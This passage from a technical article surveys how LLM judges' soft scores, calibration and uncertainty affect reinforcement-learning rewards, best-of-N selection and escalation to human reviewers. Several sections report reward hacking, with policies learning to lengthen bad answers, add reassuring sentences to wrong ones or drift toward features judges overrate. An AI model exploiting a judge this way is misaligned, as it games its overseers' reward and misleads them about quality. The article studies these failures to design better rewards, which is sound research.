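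A curved distortion of a judge's scores can change which answers training encourages, even when it preserves their order. If a judge gives three answers probabilities of 95%, 60% and 10% of being correct, the average is 55% and the middle answer gets a positive advantage of 0.05. Platt scaling with the values that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted for one of their judges (*a* = 0.718 and *b* = −0.799) changes the probabilities to 79%, 38% and 8%. The middle answer is now 0.04 below the average, so training discourages it instead of encouraging it.

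Distortions do the most harm when they affect some answers more than others. For example, a judge might be needlessly unsure about long answers and move their scores halfway towards 3. A long answer that deserves a 5 then gets a 4 and loses to a short answer that deserves a 4.5, while a long answer that deserves a 1 gets a 2 and beats a short answer that deserves a 1.5. The policy learns to keep its good answers short and make its bad answers long. No single correction curve can fix this, because a short answer that scores 4 deserves a 4, but a long answer with the same score deserves a 5.

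### Noise that the expected score leaves in place

Zheng and colleagues measured a kind of noise that reading the full distribution probably wouldn't remove. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and rewrote each in 55 ways that kept its content, for example by paraphrasing it or reordering its sections. Three judges scored the plans from 1 to 10 at temperature 0.

Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score every time it graded the same text, yet its scores for rewritten versions of a plan had an average variance as high as 1.72. Changing the order in which one plan discussed its three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. An expected score might smooth out some of these jumps, but the judge's whole distribution presumably shifts with the wording. The answers in a GRPO group are all worded differently, so this sensitivity doesn't cancel out within the group.

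For the three judges together, on medium- and high-quality plans for five people, the variance was 0.62 over exact repeats and 1.28 over rewritten versions. If the 1.28 includes the 0.62, averaging many runs would remove about half of the variance. By the formula above, a plan one point better than average in a group of eight would then get a positive advantage 91% of the time, up from 83% without averaging. That gain is useful, but the remaining errors would still penalize a good plan about one time in eleven.

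### A trial against the answer key

Developers have used token probabilities as training rewards since at least 2023. That year, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues took rewards directly from a language model's probabilities for the scores on a scale, much as G-Eval does for evaluation. Agnihotri and Kapoor list five earlier methods that use probabilities as training rewards, including that of Lee and colleagues and the probes of Xie and colleagues. None of them measured whether the judge stayed calibrated on the policy's own answers, which change during training.

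Agnihotri and Kapoor's trial, published in November 2026, did measure this. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It trained for 100 steps on 5,584 competition mathematics problems, and at each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The training runs used identical settings except for the reward, which came from one of four sources:

- a judge with a trained head, which reads the problem and the answer and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text
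- a token-probability judge, which is Qwen3.8-27B, the model that the trained-head judge is based on, with the same prompt
- the answer key, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one
- a coin toss, as a control, because earlier research had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models

Neither judge saw the answer key. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and left it unchanged during training. The trial therefore compares two readouts calibrated with the same labels, rather than calibrated scores with uncalibrated ones.

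The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. MATH500 has 500 problems, while the two AIME sets, which come from an American math competition, have only 30 each.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 837 |
| Coin toss | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 863 |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 856 |
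| Trained-head judge | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 1,049 |

Training with the trained-head judge raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 by 4.65 percentage points, while the coin-toss reward produced no significant improvement, so the reward itself must account for most of the gain. The difference between the trained-head judge and the answer key was −0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.75 to +1.5). On the hardest level of MATH500, accuracy with the trained-head judge rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. Both the judge and the answer key led the policy to write longer answers, which suggests that the extra length reflects better reasoning rather than a way of fooling the judge.

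It is much less clear that the trained head is a better reward than token probabilities. Its lead of 1.3 points has a confidence interval from −0.5 to +3.1. Halfway through training, the policy trained with token probabilities was ahead, at 74.8% against 73.9%. The trained-head policy from that point scored 74.85% when the researchers tested it again. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains a better policy.

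The trial used one training run per reward, so the confidence intervals don't cover the variation between runs. It also used one small policy and one subject. The judges were about 15 times as large as the policy, so the policy may have gained mainly from the supervision of a much stronger model. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the trained-head judge.

### Why better calibration made little difference

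The researchers had a record of whether each training answer matched the answer key, so they could check both judges on the policy's own answers. The trained head was clearly better calibrated.

| Measure on 25,600 training answers | Trained-head judge | Token-probability judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier penalty | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

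The trained head's ECE was about half that of the token probabilities, but its AUC was only slightly higher. The last row helps explain why better calibration improved the policy so little. Most of the token-probability judge's error was a consistent underestimate, and GRPO cancels whatever part is the same for every answer in a group. Some error remained because the judge undervalued correct answers in particular, but this mainly narrows the gap between right and wrong answers, which makes the updates smaller without reversing them.

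Ranking within a group matters more. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the trained-head judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the token-probability judge 52% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. But in 57% of all groups, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so a judge's ability to separate right from wrong didn't help. Agnihotri and Kapoor say this is why the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy.

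Soft scores can also cause a problem in these unanimous groups. An answer key gives eight correct answers the same reward, but a judge might give seven of them 98% and the eighth 96% for no good reason. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this gap, as it did for the scores of 10, 10, 10 and 9 in an earlier example. The eighth answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as one wrong answer among seven right ones would get with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor avoided this by leaving out the division. If a developer switches from printed verdicts to probabilities but keeps the division, the policy may spend much of its training on meaningless differences.

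A yes-or-no question also limits what the trial can show about distributions. A probability of 70% for "correct" determines the whole distribution, including its spread, so the reward already contains everything the judge reported. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected score would leave out most of the distribution's shape.

### Partial credit on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor did use a richer distribution in a second experiment, on problems that the policy mostly failed. If all eight answers are wrong, an answer key gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing. The researchers therefore asked the trained-head judge which step of the answer contained the first error, and turned its distribution over the steps into a measure of progress:

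progress = P(no error) + Σ P(first error is in step *k*) × (*k* − 1)/*n*

where *n* is the number of steps. This is the expected share of the answer that comes before the first error. Suppose an answer has four steps, and the judge gives a 20% chance of no error, a 50% chance that the first error is in step 2, and a 30% chance that it is in step 4. The progress is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.55. Taking only the most probable location, step 2, would give 0.25.

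To check that the judge was finding real errors, the researchers had the policy restart 800 failed answers from just before the step the judge identified, and again from just after it. The policy reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the step and 6.9% of the time when it restarted after. With a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% before and 9.7% after.

They then trained on the 1,758 hardest problems for 50 steps. With the answer key alone, the policy reached 75.3% on MATH500. Adding half of the progress score as partial credit for wrong answers gave 75.7%, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to +2.1 points. No run used only the most probable error location, so the experiment doesn't show whether the distribution was better than a single best guess.

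A third run replaced the answer key with the judge's probability that the answer was correct, plus partial credit. It reached 74.1%, better than the untrained policy's 72.2% but apparently worse than the run that used the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the judge's overconfidence. Its average probability on these problems was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. On the full training set it had been slightly underconfident. They attribute the change to the Platt scaling, which they had fitted on answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and suggest refitting it on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

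Overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation, because the judge still ranked the answers well, with an AUC of 0.89. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong answers 0.41. That gap of 0.32 compares with a gap of 1 when the answer key sets the rewards. Some of the narrowing was intended, since partial credit raises the rewards of wrong answers. Without division by the standard deviation, a narrower gap means smaller updates, so this policy may have learned more slowly. Its accuracy on MATH500 had hardly changed by step 25, and its accuracy on the training problems was still rising when the run ended. A higher learning rate might have reduced the difference.

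### Tests on fixed answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared the two judges with a conventional reward model on four collections of existing answers. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, outputs one unbounded number and was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Each method received the same 100 labels for calibration. The table gives Brier penalties, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

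| Test set | Conventional reward model | Token-probability judge | Trained-head judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |
| PPE, known answers | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |

The conventional reward model's raw output is a very poor probability. Passed through the logistic function, it averaged 0.90 on PPE answers, of which 47% were correct. But after a correction with 100 labels, it easily beat both judges on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which resemble its training data. So a judge designed to report probabilities does not always give better ones than a model that reports a point score, because what the model has learned about the task can matter more.

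The correction for the trained head also transferred better to new subjects. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on mathematics and applied it to general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code. In all four, it lowered the trained head's ECE but raised the token-probability judge's. The trained head was weakest on code, where programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct were right only 74% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the model reading code without running it, which doesn't reveal the unusual input that makes a hidden test fail. Refitting on 100 labelled programs cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 but couldn't supply the missing information.

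One of these tests indicates that the two judges in the training trial differed in more than their readout, which the researchers describe as the only difference. When they trained a new head on the hidden states of the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B, its Brier penalty on PPE was 0.198, compared with 0.217 for that model's token probabilities and 0.177 for a new head on the hidden states of FuturixAI's model. So only about half of the advantage came from using a head instead of token probabilities, and the rest came from differences in the underlying model.

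### A small probe and a larger judge that writes

An August 2026 experiment by Xie and colleagues compares soft scores with written verdicts more directly, although the judges also differed in other ways. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions with GRPO, using four answers per question, and varied only the judge. The probes gave each criterion a probability, and the reward was the weighted average of these probabilities. The 8B written judge printed a 1 or a 0 for each criterion. GPT-4o then graded the trained policies on 100 new questions.

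| Judge used in training | GPT-4o's score for the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The policy trained with the 1.7B probe scored higher than the one trained with the much larger written judge. This is encouraging for small judges, but it is weak evidence about soft scores because the judges differ in both size and how the researchers extracted their verdicts. The probe had also learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o graded the final policies, which gave the probe an advantage whether or not its scores were soft. Isolating the effect of soft scores would require training another policy with the same probe's probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, which Xie and colleagues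 don't report doing. Each result comes from a single training run, and the intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap.

In 100 blind comparisons, people also preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe 72 times and the untrained model 6 times. This confirms that the training worked, but nobody compared that policy with the one trained with the written judge.

Among the 8B judges, written verdicts did better than the probe, at 0.594 against 0.506. The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o on fixed answers more often than the smaller probes did, yet it trained the worst policy. The researchers looked at eight groups of answers from the end of training to find out why.

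| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 |

The 8B probe gave nearly every answer the maximum reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Although each of the written judge's verdicts was only a 1 or a 0, its rewards varied the most, because the rubrics had several criteria and different answers failed different ones. Soft scores break ties only if they differ, and an overconfident probe can produce more near-ties than a judge that prints whole numbers. The direction of cause is uncertain because these figures come from the end of training, when the policy may already have learned to write answers that the 8B probe rated too highly.

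### Changing only the readout, or only the noise

The cleanest test would train several policies with the same judge and change only whether the reward is the sampled, most probable or expected score. *Z-Reward* (2026) comes close. It trains a judge of generated images by reinforcement learning and compares rewarding the judge's own scores based on the number it writes with rewarding them based on the expected score of its full distribution, keeping all other settings the same. The judge learned more slowly when the reward used the written number, because scores of 3.8 and 4.2 may both appear as a 4 and earn the same reward.

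This is useful evidence that the mechanism is real, especially since the judge reasons before it scores, which usually leaves little difference between the printed and expected scores. But the model being trained here is the judge itself. When a policy learns from a separate judge, the judge's biases may matter more than the rounding of its scores, and faster early progress may not lead to a better policy.

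Two other experiments give reasons not to expect too much from reducing noise, since a reward must also measure the right thing. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to plan group travel with different kinds of reward. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, scores from a fixed rubric had a variance of about 0.8 across rewritten plans for five or eight people, compared with 1.6 for a single overall grade. Yet the policy trained with the rubric did slightly worse at satisfying the travellers, scoring 6.31 against 6.50 for the policy trained with the overall grade. The untrained model scored 6.17. Their own method, which grades each traveller's satisfaction separately and combines the grades with fixed weights, reached 7.07. It also checks facts with software tools, so steadier scores can't explain all of the improvement.

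In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared rewards that differed only in how many attempts they averaged. Their policy writes a plan, which a second, fixed model uses to write a program. Part of the reward is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate, estimated from one, three or five attempts. The trained policies' plans led to correct programs in 53.8%, 54.9% and 53.2% of cases, respectively. The researchers suggest that averaging over five attempts made the reward too conservative, but averaging doesn't change a reward's expected value, and differences this small could easily be chance on the roughly 1,200 test items. The noise came from the second model's attempts rather than a judge's scores, but going from one attempt to five cuts the variance of the estimate by 80%, and the policy showed no clear benefit.

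## Can the spread of scores limit over-optimisation?

The spread of scores can help limit over-optimisation, but only when the judge's scores for the answers it overrates are widely spread. Over-optimisation means training or selecting so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In one training experiment, penalising uncertain rewards delayed the decline in true quality and produced a better policy. In another, policies learned to produce kinds of answers that all five reward models in a group overrated, and a penalty on spread can do little about those.

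### Why the highest score is often an overestimate

Suppose 49% of a policy's answers deserve a 3, 49% deserve a 4, and 2% deserve a 1 because of a hidden error. The judge scores the 3s and 4s correctly but misses the error and gives the flawed answers a 5. The table shows what happens when a developer picks the answer with the highest score.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Average judge score of the pick | Average true score of the pick |
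|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.53 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 8% | 4.02 | 3.71 |
| 16 | 28% | 4.28 | 3.17 |
| 64 | 73% | 4.73 | 1.82 |

The judge is right about 98% of the answers. Picking the highest-scored of four answers improves the result, but picking the highest-scored of 64 is much worse than taking an answer at random. Training a policy on these scores has a similar effect, because it makes the overrated answers more common.

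Random errors are less harmful when their typical size is the same for every answer. If true quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 answers scores about 2.5 points above average, and its true quality is about 1.25 points above average. That answer is still a good choice, even though its score is a large overestimate.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how the effect of adding candidates depends on the judge's errors. If the errors are normally distributed with constant spread, more candidates always help. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, selection from a growing pool eventually does no better than random choice. If the errors are largest on bad answers, as in the table, it can do worse than random. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*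 (2025), true quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Declines seem to be uncommon when the number of candidates is moderate. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few declines, all in code generation. But ordinary benchmarks can easily miss the problem, because with 64 candidates about half of the picks come from the top 1% of scores, which hardly affect a judge's average accuracy.

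A perfectly calibrated judge would not have this problem. If the answers to a prompt with an expected score of 4.7 really averaged 4.7, choosing the answer with the highest expected score would be best on average, and penalising uncertainty could only make the choice worse. The argument for a penalty is that judges are least likely to be calibrated on the answers that selection and training favour.

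### What a penalty does

A developer can subtract a multiple of the spread from the expected score, use a low quantile such as the 10th percentile, or give less weight in training to responses with uncertain scores. Suppose a judge gives response X a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 1, and response Y a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3.

| Response | Expected score | Standard deviation | Expected score minus half the standard deviation | 10th percentile |
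|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.8 | 1.83 | 2.88 | 1 |
| Y | 3.6 | 0.49 | 3.36 | 3 |

X has the higher expected score, but Y does better on both cautious measures. If the judge is too optimistic and only half of the responses like X deserve a 5, their true average is 3, so Y is the right choice.

The same penalty can reject a good answer because it is unusual. Suppose a textbook proof has a small gap, and the judge gives it a 100% chance of a 4. A second proof uses a method the judge can't fully follow, so the judge gives it an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 2. Its expected score is 4.4, but subtracting half the standard deviation lowers this to 3.8, so the textbook proof ranks higher. If the judge's probabilities are right, the textbook proof is worse by 0.4 points on average. A policy trained with this penalty would learn to avoid methods that its judge can't easily follow.

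Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula:

adjusted reward = −β ln(average of e^(−*r*/β))

The average is over the judge's distribution of rewards *r*. A smaller β means more caution. A very large β gives the expected score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest possible score in the judge's distribution. If the distribution is normal, the formula equals exactly the mean minus variance/(2β).

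That shortcut can fail badly on a distribution with two peaks. The scores for response B from the opening section are split evenly between 1 and 5. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives 1.35, but the shortcut gives −1, below the lowest score on the scale.

Using the formula also assumes that caution is right. Hahami and colleagues derive it by assuming an adversary shifts the judge's probabilities towards low scores. They also give a Bayesian derivation with no adversary, in which uncertainty raises the reward. With β = 2, response B gets 2.13 under the cautious version and 3.87 under the Bayesian one, while response A, whose score is certain to be 3, gets 3 under both. The developer therefore needs a reason to think that the judge's errors are mostly overestimates, and the selection effect can be one.

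### Learning quantiles with the pinball loss

To use a low quantile, a developer needs a model that predicts it. The pinball loss trains a model to predict any chosen quantile. If *q* is the predicted quantile, *r* is the actual rating, and τ is the quantile's level (0.1 for the 10th percentile), the penalty is

τ × (*r* − *q*) if the rating is above the prediction

(1 − τ) × (*q* − *r*) if the rating is below it

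For the 10th percentile, a prediction one point too high has a loss of 0.9, and a prediction one point too low has a loss of 0.1. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the average loss until 10% of the ratings are below it. At τ = 0.5, both errors have the same loss, and the best prediction is the median. Averaged over all quantiles, the pinball loss is half the ranked probability score, so it has the same advantages.

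*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied this loss to an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The new model predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty. A small network then sets each attribute's weight for a given prompt. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single number for each attribute.

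Dorka combines the attributes by averaging their quantiles, which can hide a conflict between them. If a response certainly deserves a 0 for safety and a 1 for helpfulness, and the two have equal weight, the combined distribution puts all its probability on 0.5.

Dorka trained a policy to maximise the average of −e^(−λ*r*), which penalises low rewards heavily, instead of the expected reward. The 5th to 25th percentiles of its rewards were higher than those of a policy trained on the expected reward, and its expected reward was about the same. But Dorka scored both policies only with the reward model used to train them, so the test could not have revealed whether that model overrated some kind of answer.

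### A Gaussian reward model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, did test their policies with a separate judge. Their model, PURM, gives each response a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. Like distributional preference learning, described earlier, it learns these from preferences alone. The probability of preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = average of logistic(*z*)

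where *z* follows a normal curve with mean μᴀ − μʙ and standard deviation √(*s*ᴀ² + *s*ʙ²). The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice.

Suppose A's mean is 2 points higher than B's. With no spread, the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If *z* has a standard deviation of 2, this falls to 77%. The extra spread raises the penalty if the rater chose A and lowers it if the rater chose B, since B's probability rises from 12% to 23%. Training therefore narrows the distributions when the model predicts correctly and widens them when it is wrong.

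Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much a response's curve overlaps with those of other recent responses:

adjusted reward = μ − λ × average overlap

The overlap is 1 for identical curves and close to 0 for curves that barely touch. Suppose the other responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with a mean of 3 has an overlap of 0.32 if its standard deviation is 1 and 0.62 if it is 3, so among high-scoring responses the adjustment penalises uncertain ones more. But a response that matches the others has an overlap of 1 and gets the largest penalty. The adjustment therefore also favours responses that differ from the others, and it barely penalises a response that the model confidently overrates.

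The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on chat prompts with PPO. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's. The table includes ensembles of five ordinary reward models. A developer can combine their scores by averaging them, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, or taking the lowest score.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
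| One ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Average of five, minus variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

This is the best evidence here that a penalty can help in training. With λ set to 0, PURM did about as well as the ordinary reward model, so the gain seems to come from the penalty rather than from better average scores. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the overlap worked less well. With λ at 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The penalty delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The results are reported without margins of error, so the smaller differences between the ensembles may be due to chance.

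### Weighting advantages by interval width

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the rewards unchanged but adjusts how strongly each one affects training. The method trains a reward model with the pinball loss and uses its median as the reward. It then uses held-out human ratings to find how wide the model's intervals must be to contain 90% of the ratings. A response's interval is wide where its predicted quantiles are far apart.

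The method converts each width into a noise variance and subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards. What remains is the "signal" variance, an estimate of how much the answers truly differ. The new GRPO advantage is

signal / (signal + noise of this answer) × (reward − group mean) / √signal

In the researchers' example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and a long, repetitive one gets 20. The four answers in the group have a mean reward of 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66.

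If the repetitive answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each, the signal variance is about 18 and the repetitive answer's advantage falls to about +0.4. But the good answer's advantage is −0.22, slightly worse than before, because the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the score of 20 has inflated. A mean that used the same reliability weights would be about 6.1, below the good answer's score.

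The conversion from widths to variances also seems to overestimate the noise. For a normal curve, dividing *half* the width of a 90% interval by 1.645 gives the standard deviation. The formula divides the full width, which makes every noise variance four times too large. When the average noise exceeds the group's variance, the method gives almost no weight to any answer in the group.

Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their main experiments test only predictions on existing answers. Among the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, their model explained 54.3% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. They leave broader tests of training, and of severe changes in the policy's answers, to future work.

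### Disagreement is not ignorance

A wide distribution can reflect disagreement among people (aleatoric uncertainty) or limits in what the judge has learned (epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. A defence against over-optimisation needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but Dorka describes the model as capturing aleatoric uncertainty.

If a judge correctly predicts how the earlier poem divides its readers, penalising the spread discourages divisive poems. The developer may want this, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. Conversely, suppose raters always liked answers that ended with a reassuring sentence, and the policy learns to add one to wrong answers. The judge may give these answers a 5 with almost no spread, so the penalty would leave the reward almost unchanged.

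Sun and colleagues tested PURM for both kinds of uncertainty. Its uncertainty rose as they reversed more of the training labels, up to half. It was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, whereas an ensemble's uncertainty was similar for all of them. This suggests that PURM's uncertainty can identify unfamiliar subjects. But a policy in training keeps answering the same kinds of prompts, and the danger is that its answers drift towards features that the reward model scores highly.

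Pan and colleagues' intervals have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and training is meant to change that distribution. A judge can also become overconfident when the problems get harder, as Agnihotri and Kapoor found.

### Ensembles share mistakes

Reward models may disagree about an answer even when each rates it with confidence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models. The models in some ensembles were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on general text), while those in others shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for preference training.

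In the researchers' best-of-N experiments on summaries, the summaries chosen by average score across five separately pretrained models beat the original policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for models with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single models. Subtracting the standard deviation usually made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best method or close to it. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors rather than from penalising disagreement.

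As training continued, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially if they had separate pretraining, so their disagreement gave some information about drift. But they all rewarded some of the same faults. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, about half of its outputs became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference, and became short and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can make the same wrong extrapolation.

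Five models also give a poor estimate of spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71% for normally distributed scores. More members would improve the estimate but take more compute to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, in which the members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small add-on modules called LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the adapters limited reward hacking better. Sharing a network probably makes members more likely to make the same mistakes, though, since separate pretraining helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

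### Penalising unfamiliar answers directly

Another approach measures how unusual an answer is, rather than the spread of its scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on the policy's typical answers to predict a reward model's hidden states. Its predictions should be worse on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly penalises answers whose internal features are far from those of the policy's answers before reinforcement learning.

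Yu and colleagues trained their network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they chose from 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus unfamiliarity | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

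On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidates grew, and the penalty removed this decline. But choosing the most familiar answer, with no reward model at all, worked almost as well there and better on the other two sets. This may be because these questions have one right answer, which a policy's typical answers may be more likely to contain, whereas the most typical of 512 essays is unlikely to be the best.

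An earlier method keeps the overall distribution of selected answers close to the policy's usual one. Yu and colleagues criticise it for rejecting good answers that are slightly unusual, but their own penalty could also reject the unusual proof in the earlier example.

A developer can also select less aggressively by drawing an answer at random, with better odds for higher-scoring answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. The best setting depended on the kind of error the scorer made.

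### When scores look good but choices are poor

All of these penalties rely on the judge usually giving the better answer to a prompt a higher score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests that assumption. For each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, GPT-5 scored four responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, but choosing the response with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved.

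Most of the agreement between GPT-5 and the reference came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got poor responses from every model, and both GPT-5 and the reference gave those responses low scores. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose between responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs were tied.

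Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The best judge did much better, so the problem is partly due to the judges' ability. Calibration didn't solve the problem. A correction that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the gain from selection almost unchanged.

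Landesberg then tested whether a judge's uncertainty could identify its bad choices. On 500 prompts, the judge either scored each response five times or stated a 95% interval with each score. The spread of the repeated scores and the width of the intervals each correlated at 0.26 with how much better the best response was than the judge's choice. The gap between the judge's top two scores correlated at only 0.01, mainly because the top scores were nearly always tied. The stated 95% intervals were too narrow, since only 74% contained the reference score.

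A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation. The width of the intervals also correlated more strongly with how serious the judge's mistakes were (0.34) than with whether it had made one (0.08). A penalty has to mark down particular responses, but these measures apply to a whole prompt and can't show which of its four responses to mark down. They may be more useful for deciding which prompts to check.

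## How can human overseers use a judge's uncertainty?

Overseers can accept a judge's confident verdicts and check the rest, a practice known as escalation. Uncertain cases may go to a stronger AI judge first, and to a person only if that judge is also unsure. In tests that escalated cases to a stronger judge, escalating the uncertain ones corrected more errors than escalating the same number at random. But escalation misses errors that a judge makes with confidence. There is also little evidence that a judge can distinguish questions people disagree about from questions it can't answer.

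People can review only a small share of the grades in a training run. In the trial by Agnihotri and Kapoor described earlier, the policy wrote 25,600 answers in 100 steps. Reviewing a tenth of them at five minutes each would take more than 200 hours.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose a review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $20. If a verdict has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $20. A review is worthwhile when

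(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of a review

which here means that *p* is below 90%. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that no other threshold minimises the expected cost.

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 600 have a 97% chance of being correct and 400 have a 75% chance.

| Rule | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
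|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 118 | $2,360 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Review verdicts below 90% | 400 | 18 | $1,160 |

An overconfident judge can eliminate this saving. If it assigns 95% confidence to the verdicts that are right only 75% of the time, nothing falls below the threshold, so the system accepts everything and costs $2,360, more than reviewing every case. Underconfidence also wastes money. A judge that assigns 87% confidence to the verdicts that are right 97% of the time would send all 1,000 cases to review.

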